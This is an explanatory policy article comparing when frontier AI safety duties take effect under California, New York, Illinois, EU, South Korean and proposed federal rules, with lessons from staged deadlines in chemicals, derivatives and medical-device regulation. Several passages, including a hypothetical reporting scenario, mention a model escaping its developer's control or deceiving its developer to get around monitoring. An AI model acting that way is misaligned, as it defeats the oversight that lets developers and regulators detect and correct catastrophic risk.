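# Phase-in timelines for frontier AI safety duties and the risk of a regulatory race to the bottom

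## What does it mean to phase in a safety duty?

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A developer may have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to a public authority, or hire an outside auditor. Legislatures usually give firms some time to prepare, and may give more time for some duties than for others. A phase-in is a schedule under which a law's duties take effect on different dates, or apply to different firms from different dates. The lead time is the time between the adoption of a duty and the day it takes effect.

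California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that phase in frontier AI safety duties, but on different schedules. Legislators have to decide how much lead time to give before each duty takes effect. A slow schedule in one place may also put competitive pressure on governments elsewhere.

### Which models and which firms

The three American states define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. In the newest law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks.

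A chip that performed a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days if they never idled. The count is cumulative, so it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 3 × 10^25 on later training has crossed the threshold, though neither stage would have done so alone.

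Legislators use training computation as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers it a useful one because models trained with more computation tend to do better on benchmark tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds in general as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. A high threshold also limits the burden to the few companies that can afford such a training run, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts as an advantage. But Epoch AI warns that, as the industry advances, any fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless legislators raise it. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations.

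Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in a law-firm briefing, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, that California and New York use the same figure. A start-up with a huge training run and $100 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one, and a supermarket chain that only uses someone else's model is neither. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a frontier developer can become a large one on 1 January without changing its models.

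### What the duties require

The heaviest duties concern catastrophic risk. The Illinois act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

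A safety framework is the developer's published document on how it assesses and limits such risks. A large developer must state which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, what it does when a model has them, how it protects the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

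The pre-release report, which the statutes call a transparency report, covers a single model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions, before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

Developers send an incident report to the authorities after something has gone wrong, for instance when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, or when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report each incident, starting when they have good reason to believe it occurred. This deadline is separate from the duty's lead time, which runs once, before developers have to comply.

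In an independent audit, the developer pays a third party to check whether it has complied. The Illinois act bars financial interests between the two, forbids payment that depends on the result, and gives the auditor access to unredacted material. Whistleblower protection prohibits a developer from silencing or punishing employees who work on these risks and disclose a danger or a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Of the three states, only Illinois imposes all five duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires audits, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

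### Four dates that people confuse

Press reports often give a law one start date. There are at least four candidates.

Adoption is the day the legislature or other rule-maker gives the text final approval. Entry into force is the day the text becomes part of the law, which for EU regulations is usually the twentieth day after official publication. Firms do not necessarily have to do anything on either date. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* that a rule in force already has legal effects but may not yet be mandatory. Firms must comply from the application date. A single law can have many application dates, and *Article 113* of the EU's AI Act, in its 2026 version, lists seven.

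The enforcement date is the day from which an authority can penalise a breach. Normally it is the same as the application date, when the duty takes effect, as the European Commission's *What to consider when legislation has been revised*, a guide to product rules, assumes. But a legislature can separate the two, as the EU did for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts fines a year after the duties. During such a gap, a firm that ignores the duty is breaking the law, although the authority cannot fine it. A careful company may comply anyway, but one that treats fines as a cost of doing business has little reason to. The enforcement date is therefore a better predictor than the application date of what the least willing firms will do.

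In American usage, an act's "effective date" may be only the first of several application dates, although the term sounds as if it covers everything in the act.

### Ways of staging a law

Legislators can phase in a law duty by duty, so that simple obligations begin first and those that need new staff or institutions begin later. The order matters because some duties depend on others. For example, an auditor cannot check a developer against a safety framework the developer has not yet written.

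Staging by size gives smaller firms more time to comply. It looks like a permanent exemption on the day a law starts, but the duty later applies to smaller firms too. Under a $500 million revenue test, a frontier developer below the threshold never has to write a safety framework unless its revenue grows enough. For firms that do cross the threshold, the test works as a phase-in with a separate start date for each firm.

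A law can also treat new models differently from legacy models, meaning those already on the market when the duty starts to apply. Legacy models often get extra time or a full exemption, on the grounds that a developer cannot easily redo the testing and record-keeping for a finished model. This gives developers an incentive to release models just before that date. The strength of this incentive depends largely on how big an update must be before the law treats the updated model as new.

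Finally, legislators can start the duties on time but delay the penalties. This gives the authority time to answer questions and correct mistakes, and gives firms time to practise complying.

Illinois combines several of these methods. The state Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026 and the House on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must have a disclosure statement on file that identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons. The safety framework becomes compulsory a year later. The audit duty begins on the same day as the framework, or 90 days after a firm first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A firm that first passed the revenue line in calendar year 2028 would face the audit duty from about the start of April 2029. The lead time from the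 governor's signature is just under six months for the disclosure statement and just under eighteen for the framework. The act gives no later start date for the pre-release report, even though a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, which is not required until 2028.

### Whether to wait

The case for waiting is that compliance takes time to prepare. The European Commission's guide to product rules justifies transition periods by saying that firms need time to adjust without disrupting production and sales. For AI developers, Levi and colleagues see the Illinois schedule as time to build compliance programmes, coordinate them with those for California and New York, and perhaps run a trial audit before the first required one. Auditors also need people who understand frontier model safety and have no financial tie to the developer, and such people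 may be scarce at first. The state agency has to design forms, open a secure channel for incident reports and work out each firm's share of the fees. If the duties began before any of this was in place, developers would file documents that nobody could assess, and the poor quality of those first filings might become the accepted standard.

The case against waiting is that the risk continues in the meantime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows roughly eightfold during an eighteen-month lead time, so the first models a duty covers may be quite unlike those legislators had in mind. Incidents during the wait may go unreported, which deprives regulators of evidence they would need to improve the rules. A distant date also gives opponents time to seek a postponement.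 In the findings of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators stated that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. This weakens the argument for a long lead time for frameworks, but not for audits, where there may be a shortage of auditors.

### Races to the bottom, and the role of dates

Choosing the date when a safety duty takes effect becomes a shared problem if governments watch each other. In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions weaken or delay their rules in response to one another, to a level that each would reject if all could commit together. The idea developed in American debates about company law, after New Jersey and then Delaware offered lenient terms to attract incorporations.

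Suppose two governments in a race to the bottom would both like audits to begin in 2028. Each fears that the other will postpone and win investment in data centres, so each moves its date to 2030. The dates still match, so neither has gained an advantage, and both have later audits than they wanted. A government that postpones because it has no qualified auditors is not in a race, since it would have done the same without rivals. Two governments are also not in a race if both relax a rule because they have come to think it useless.

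Competition between developers is different from competition between governments. A company that cuts its safety testing short because a competitor has just released a model is responding to a market. This can happen under a single national law, so it doesn't show that governments are undercutting each other. The two kinds of competition do interact, because a developer under pressure from competitors has a reason to lobby for a later date, and a common date can ease that pressure by putting the same costs on everyone at once.

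Firms can respond to differences between governments' rules through regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to locate, train or release models in order to face lighter or later rules. The scope for arbitrage depends on what a rule attaches to. A location rule binds only firms or activities inside the jurisdiction, so a firm can escape it by moving. A market-access rule binds any firm that supplies the market, wherever it is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three state laws as market-access rules that reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. A firm could not avoid such a rule by moving its head office, but it might by releasing a model later in that state or not at all.

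A strict duty has no binding force until it applies, so a weaker duty that applies sooner can prevent more harm. Suppose the danger stays constant over three years, and one rule would prevent all the harm but binds only after two years, while another would prevent half of it and binds at once. The strict rule prevents twelve months' worth of harm and the weak one eighteen. In general, if the danger is constant over *T* months and the weak rule is a fraction *f* as effective as the strict one, the strict rule loses its advantage once its delay exceeds (1 − *f*) × *T*, here eighteen months. A delay does the most damage when the period of concern is short and close. Over ten years, a two-year delay matters much less, and if most of the danger in the three-year example falls in the third year, the strict rule prevents more harm.

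A long phase-in is also a less noticeable concession than weak wording. A government can leave the requirements of a demanding law intact and still lighten it by setting a later start date, and anyone who compares only the requirements of two laws will miss the difference. The Illinois act repeats, almost word for word, the ten topics that California requires in a safety framework. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), and the Illinois framework duty starts two years after that. The gap probably matters little here, because a large developer with users in both states must publish a framework under California's law anyway.

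## Which frontier AI duties start when?

California gave developers less notice than any other jurisdiction in the table below. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) reports that developers' duties began just over three months later, on 1 January 2026. Illinois has allowed nearly six times as long for its safety framework.

Lead times in the table are rounded to the nearest month and run from the final vote or signature that approved each text. This final step was the Council's vote in the EU, the National Assembly's vote in South Korea, and the governor's signature in the American states.

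| Law and duties | Adopted | Apply from | Penalties from | Lead time (months) | Models already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 14 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Same day | 3 | No pre-release report unless substantially modified; framework covers them |
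| South Korea AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | 13 | No separate date |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Same day | 12 (9 from the amendment) | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, all duties except framework and audit | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Same day | 6 | No pre-release report unless substantially modified |
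| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 (audit later for some firms) | Same day | 18 | Framework covers them |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill), framework, audit and registration | Not law | One year after enactment (later for some firms) | Same day | 12 | Framework covers them |

### Duties already in effect

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, a category close to what the American statutes call foundation models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

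These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year after the act entered into force. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Article 111 of the act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The EU amended the act in 2026 to postpone its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but did not change these dates.

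A few weeks' difference in release date can therefore matter a great deal. A provider that released a model in July 2025 had two years before any duties applied to that model. If it had waited until September 2025, all the duties would have applied immediately, though the Commission could not have fined it for the first eleven months. For a model released in September 2026, the duties applied and the Commission could impose fines from the day of release.

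In California, by contrast, the framework, pre-release report, incident and whistleblower duties all began on the same day, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review also lists provisions that start on 1 January 2027, but these bind the state. By that date the Office of Emergency Services must begin to publish anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must begin to report on whistleblower disclosures. New York's first public report of this kind is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that, so anyone who wants to learn from incident data will at first depend on California.

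South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of high-performance systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to maintain a process for monitoring and responding to incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold for high-performance systems at 10^26 operations, along with other criteria. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the earliest possible fine would come in January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That would have little effect on a frontier developer, so the end of the grace period matters less here than the equivalent date in the EU.

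### One starting date in New York

New York's duties all begin on 1 January 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026. The first version was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that provision with the fixed date.

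Ninety days from 19 December 2025 ended on 19 March 2026, so on a literal count the first version had been in effect for eight days when the governor signed the amendment that postponed it. The amendment also repealed and replaced the whole article containing the duties, which means developers have had about nine months with the final wording, not twelve.

That is still three times the lead time California allowed for much the same obligations. New York's legislators made the same finding as California's about voluntary safety frameworks, so legislators who believe firms are largely ready do not necessarily set a short lead time.

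From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The act sets no earlier date for registration. The office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the act can also add duties by regulation. The act lists some possible duties, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks or provide further information after an incident, but sets no lead time for them.

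### What Illinois leaves until 2028

Under the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text, only the safety framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. The other developer duties start on 1 January 2027, either because the text gives that date or because they have no date of their own and start when the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine begins a long list of duties, including pre-release reports and incident reports, with the words "beginning January 1, 2028", which can give the impression that they all start then.

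So the disclosure statement, pre-release reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and whistleblower protections all come first. Some of these duties fit awkwardly with a framework that comes a year later. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But during 2027 Illinois does not require the developer to have a process for making such assessments, so on a literal reading, a developer that made none would have nothing to send.

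The pre-release report also depends on the framework, but one that the developer wrote for California would meet the act's definition. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and does not limit the term to a document written under Illinois law. The same reading applies to the ban on misleading statements, which also starts in 2027. If a large developer publishes a framework for California and makes a materially false statement about complying with it, Illinois can act against that statement a year before the state itself requires a framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

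The audit report may also arrive months after the audit duty begins. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "annually retain" an independent auditor, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. An engagement that begins in January could therefore last for most of the year, and the developer then has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer might even argue that it satisfies the annual duty by hiring the auditor in December. The state should rule out that reading in guidance.

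Illinois's annual audit requirement still starts two years earlier than the one California considered. A previous version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. *SB 53*, an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, explains that the delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. California dropped the requirement before enacting the law. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set. The definitions and most of the duties support this view, but the states did not coordinate their dates as closely.

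### Models already on the market

How each of the three states treats older models depends on the duty. None gives them a general exemption or a later deadline.

The pre-release report covers only new or substantially modified models, so a developer that released a model in 2025 and has not substantially modified it since does not have to report on it, however widely people use it. A large developer's framework, by contrast, must cover its frontier models regardless of age, and incident reporting also covers older models. If a model released in 2025 causes a reportable incident in February 2027, its developer must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours.

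New York and Illinois largely let the developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. Its framework must describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that requires a large change before it reports again can keep updating an old model for a long time without a new report. The federal bill would instead have the Commerce Department write the criteria within 180 days of enactment. It gives examples of significant changes, such as releasing a model's weights or adding a new feature.

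The EU's approach is more generous at first and stricter later. Providers of older models get two extra years, but from August 2027 they must meet the same duties as other providers, even if they have not changed the models.

### Who faces a penalty

Smaller frontier developers in New York and Illinois must file pre-release and incident reports once the laws apply, but for most purposes there is no date when these duties become enforceable against them. New York's main penalty provision covers only large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's engrossed bill, the version that passed the state Senate, has the same restriction and limits. A company with $200 million in revenue that released a frontier model without any report would be breaking the law in both states, but the attorney general could not fine it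 under those provisions.

For such a company, enforcement effectively begins on the 1 January after its revenue passes $500 million. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, and a firm can train a very capable model before it earns much. This weakens the argument a legislator might make for the delay, that a young firm needs a few years to learn the rules.

The EU's penalties have no revenue threshold and are much larger. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €15 million for a firm with $500 million in turnover and $600 million for a firm with $20 billion. For a firm that weighs fines against the cost of compliance, August 2026 was a more important date than any of the American ones.

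### The proposed federal timetable

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, with text dated 22 July 2026. It has not become law, and most of its deadlines run from enactment, so they have no calendar dates yet.

A large frontier developer would have to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register with the Commerce Department within one year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would then have about six months to write one that complied. The state laws give firms no comparable period to prepare for detailed rules, because none of them requires the state to write such rules.

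If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary's requirements would be due by 30 June 2027 and the developers' frameworks on 1 January 2028, the same day Illinois's framework duty starts. Section 4 of the bill sets no waiting period for pre-release reports. Firms would have to submit incident reports through a channel that the Under Secretary has up to 180 days to create, so they might be required to report incidents for some months before they could do so.

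The federal bill defines "large" differently from the state laws. The developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. Firms would check their status on the first day of every month, whereas status under the state laws depends only on the previous calendar year. A developer could become large on 1 May and owe its first federal framework at the end of July.

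The U.S. House bill adds a category of very large frontier developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months. They would need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who checks compliance, the federal verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

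This last duty would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with the capacity to do the work, or 90 days after the developer qualified as very large, whichever is later. If the first licence came on 1 January 2028, the duty would start on 1 January 2029. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never start, because the provision has no long-stop date (a date on which a duty begins regardless of other events).

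The bill's penalties are heavier than the states' and also apply to smaller firms. Any frontier developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report published thirty days late could in principle cost $30 million.

### China, Japan and the United Kingdom

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. Not every country with advanced AI companies shares this consensus.

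China has binding rules on generative AI that are in some respects stricter than the American ones. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. But these rules cover services offered to the public and what they produce. China has no statute requiring developers who train models above a set amount of computation to publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

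Japan's 2025 AI promotion act asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that do not. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with developers, who can decline. Developers in Japan and the UK therefore have no application date to prepare for. This could put pressure on countries that do have one if developers stood to gain by moving to Japan or the UK, but American and European rules would still apply to models offered in the US and Europe.

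### A developer that qualifies on 1 January 2028

Suppose an American company has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. It trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in the three states, the EU and South Korea in March 2027. It releases a successor on 1 May 2028.

The company is a frontier developer from the start. In March 2027 it must produce a basic pre-release report in California, New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois both accept a system card (the technical description developers commonly publish with a model) if it contains the required information, so one document can serve for both. The company must also report incidents in all three states. It does not yet need a framework, and New York and Illinois cannot use their main penalty provisions against it.

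The EU makes no allowance for the company's size. The company passes 10^25 operations partway through training, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. All the duties for models with systemic risk apply on release, and the Commission can fine the company from that day. South Korea's safety duties also apply if the model meets that country's other criteria. The safety duties in both jurisdictions stay the same when the company's revenue passes $500 million.

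On 1 January 2028 the company becomes a large frontier developer in all three states. From that day it must have a published framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, and Illinois and California require an anonymous channel for employees. The statutes allow no extra time to meet these duties. A company whose sales passed $500 million in June 2027 would have six months to get ready, but one that passed that threshold on 15 December would have seventeen days. A well-run company would therefore prepare using its sales forecast rather than wait for its accounts.

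The audit is the exception, because in Illinois the duty to retain an auditor starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies. For a company that qualifies on 1 January 2028, that is 31 March. If the auditor delivered a report on 30 September, the company would have to publish it, with any permitted redactions, by 30 October.

The company must also give all three states summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. On the default three-month schedule, the first would be due around the start of April 2028.

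Suppose a company learns on 10 February 2028 that one of its models has deceived it to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company must report this to New York and Illinois by 13 February. California allows 15 days, until 25 February, unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the company has 24 hours to alert an authority. California's longer deadline helps little, because the company will already have had to write up the incident for the other two states.

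When the successor comes out on 1 May 2028, its pre-release report must include the additional material that large developers must provide. The March 2027 model needs only its existing basic report unless the company substantially modifies the model. The company must review its framework and renew its disclosure statement in Illinois by 1 January 2029. Its New York statement lasts until 1 January 2030 if nothing material changes.

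If Congress had enacted the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the company would probably have met the federal revenue test long before 2028, so its status would depend on its spending. If it had reached $1 billion in AI spending by 1 October 2027, its federal framework, audit and registration would be due on 1 January 2028, and it would need an auditor three months earlier than Illinois requires. If it had first qualified on 1 November, the federal date would be 30 January 2028. The company would be too small to need a licensed verifier.

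These duties can also lapse. If the company's revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would stop being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and the state laws would no longer require it to keep a framework or hire an auditor, even if its models had become more capable. If its revenue recovered in 2029, the duties would return on 1 January 2030. Illinois would not allow another 90 days for the audit, because that period runs only from the day a developer first qualifies.

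## What happened to staged deadlines in other industries?

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and California once planned to wait until 2030 so that an AI auditing industry could grow. Regulators of chemicals, derivatives, medical devices and company accounts have tried similar schedules, in which some firms or products had to comply first and the rest had more time. Only the chemicals regulators kept to their original dates.

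| Rule | First group | Last group | What happened to the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU chemicals registration (REACH) | Largest quantities and worst hazards, 2010 | Small quantities, 2018 | Held |
| Margin for uncleared derivatives | Largest dealers, September 2016 | Smaller portfolios, September 2022 | First group nine months late, last group 33 months late |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | New devices, May 2021 | Older devices, end of 2027 or 2028 | First date a year late, last date more than three years late |
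| US auditor's test of internal controls (section 404(b)) | Companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares, late 2004 | Smaller companies | First group 14 months late, last group exempt since 2010 |

### Chemicals: fixed dates and weak dossiers

Under the EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must send the European Chemicals Agency a dossier on the substance's properties and safe use. Substances already on the market had three deadlines. According to 3E Company, a chemical-compliance firm, the deadline was 2010 for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, 2013 for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and 2018 for those between 1 and 100 tonnes.

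REACH set registration deadlines by hazard as well as quantity. *2923 more chemicals registered by industry under REACH*, a report on the 2013 deadline, notes that the most hazardous substances in the middle quantity band had already been due in 2010. Companies therefore had to register sufficiently hazardous chemicals early even if they sold less of them. The revenue test in the American state laws on frontier AI has no such exception for dangerous models.

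Large companies did most of the early work, submitting 7,299 of the 9,030 registrations ECHA counted at the 2013 deadline. In *2018 registration deadline*, Viñas (2018) put the number of substances at about 3,400 for 2010 and 3,000 for 2013, and expected up to 25,000 for 2018.

That last forecast was far too high. Food Packaging Forum reports that ECHA received 33,363 dossiers for the 2018 deadline, and that the completed registrations covered 10,708 substances, 7,462 of them registered for the first time. Over all three deadlines, companies registered about 21,550 substances against a forecast of 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). ECHA thought European production might have changed since the forecast. Regulators apparently had the poorest information about the group with the latest deadline.

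Before a company could register, it needed test data and, usually, an agreement with other companies that sold the same substance. Groups of companies registered 82% of the substances in the 2013 round, and one lead company filed first for each group. Many lead companies filed in the final days, which put pressure on the other members, so a company that prepared in good time could still have to wait for a slower competitor.

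ECHA handled late test data case by case and kept the deadline unchanged. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 672 requests for exceptional treatment in the last round. The agency accepted 576, nearly all because required test data were not ready. That was a small number compared with more than 33,000 dossiers, and the deadline was not postponed after companies that prepared on time had paid for their tests.

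But many of the dossiers were poor. *Report REACH Evaluation* describes ECHA's checks on more than 2,000 dossiers covering 700 substances, in which 70% failed to meet the legal information requirements. Even if those dossiers were worse than average, a filing deadline does not guarantee that firms file adequate information.

A firm writes its own safety framework, as it does a REACH dossier, and needs no certificate from anyone. The REACH record therefore suggests that a fixed date for frameworks can hold, and that thin documents are a bigger danger than missed deadlines. It offers much less support for staging the duty over eight years, because REACH had thousands of chemical companies to divide into groups, and a substance registered in 2018 was the same as it had been in 2010. There are only a few large AI developers, so the later groups would be almost empty, and a developer would have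 replaced most of its models before the last deadline.

### Derivatives: the smallest firms got the longest delays

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or an interest rate. A derivative is uncleared when no clearing house stands between the two parties to cover a default. Initial margin is collateral that each party sets aside in case the other fails. In September 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published minimum standards for initial margin on uncleared derivatives. National regulators then had to write those standards into their own rules.

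The duty applied first to the firms with the largest portfolios, then to smaller ones in stages. Regulators measured a portfolio by its average notional amount, the face value on which the payments in its contracts are calculated. The first phase was due on 1 December 2015, but National Law Review reports that a revision in March 2015 delayed the whole schedule by nine months. The largest dealers therefore started in September 2016, and the last of the five phases moved from December 2019 to September 2020.

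The last phase of the margin requirements would have covered every remaining firm with more than €8 billion in uncleared derivatives. In July 2019, the Basel Committee and IOSCO (2019) split this phase in two. Firms above €50 billion kept the September 2020 deadline, and those between €8 billion and €50 billion got another year. The change was meant to give firms enough time to implement the rules, according to RegTech Analyst's *Regulators give more time to live up to new margin requirement*.

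To exchange collateral, two trading partners needed contracts governing it, a custodian to hold it and systems to calculate and transfer it. Yet some firms in the last phase would have had no collateral to exchange, because the framework required it only when initial margin between two parties exceeded €50 million. In March 2019 the Basel Committee and IOSCO explained that the framework did not specify documentation, custodial or operational requirements for relationships below that threshold. A small firm that had already drawn up contracts with all its trading partners may have done some of that work unnecessarily.

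In April 2020 the regulators postponed the last two phases by another year, to September 2021 and September 2022. *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (Basel Committee and IOSCO, 2020) attributes the delay to disruption from Covid-19. The change made national rules out of date almost at once. JD Supra notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US derivatives regulator, had adopted the 2019 schedule only a month earlier. Its rule giving the smaller firms until September 2021 appeared in the Federal Register on 9 April 2020, six days after the international bodies had moved that date to 2022.

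A firm with €10 billion in derivatives that had prepared for the September 2020 deadline was ready two years early. It would eventually need the contracts and systems, but it had spent the money sooner than competitors that waited. The delays probably harmed financial safety less than one would expect from their number, because the largest dealers had been exchanging collateral since 2016.

Frontier AI has no comparable group of small firms whose deadlines come last. If Illinois moved its audit date back by two years, it would postpone audits even for the firms with the most capable models. Training computation would grow sixteenfold during that delay if it kept doubling every six months.

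The margin schedule shows that regulators in many countries can postpone a duty together. The common standard did not prevent the postponements, but it meant that a national regulator could give firms more time without acting alone. This is different from one country postponing a duty to attract business.

### Medical devices: not enough organisations to certify them

Before a manufacturer can sell most medical devices in the EU, a notified body must certify them. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation made the requirements stricter and also required notified bodies to obtain new approval, so manufacturers had to wait for the notified bodies, which had to wait for the authorities.

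The EU's Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. Manufacturers of devices with certificates under the old rules had until May 2024 at the latest to obtain new ones. In 2023 the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, because too few notified bodies were available to certify devices and many manufacturers were not ready.

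The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, counts how many notified bodies had approval in each year from 2020 to 2023. The other figures below come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed all notified bodies for the European Commission. The figures for applications and certificates are running totals.

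| Year of count | Approved notified bodies | Applications | Certificates | Date of application and certificate totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 | February 2021 |
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 | September 2021 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 | October 2022 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 | October 2023 |
| 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 | February 2026 |

When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, the bodies had issued only 340 certificates. By February 2026, applications exceeded certificates by nearly 15,000. That gap is not a count of waiting manufacturers, because the applications include refused ones and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates.

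The number of bodies is also a poor measure of their capacity. Team-NB found that by the end of 2025 only two of its 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. A body can assess only the types of device it is approved for. In the Austrian institute's survey, the most common reason for refusing an application was that it fell outside the body's field (30% of the reasons given).

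Manufacturers caused some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in an earlier round published in 2025, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time the process took and notified bodies for 42%. The bodies rarely gave a lack of resources as their reason for refusing an application, but they may still have been short of resources, since an overworked body can accept an application and process it slowly.

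Certification is still slow. Among the bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a product and its manufacturer's quality management system, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and another 31% took 19 to 24 months.

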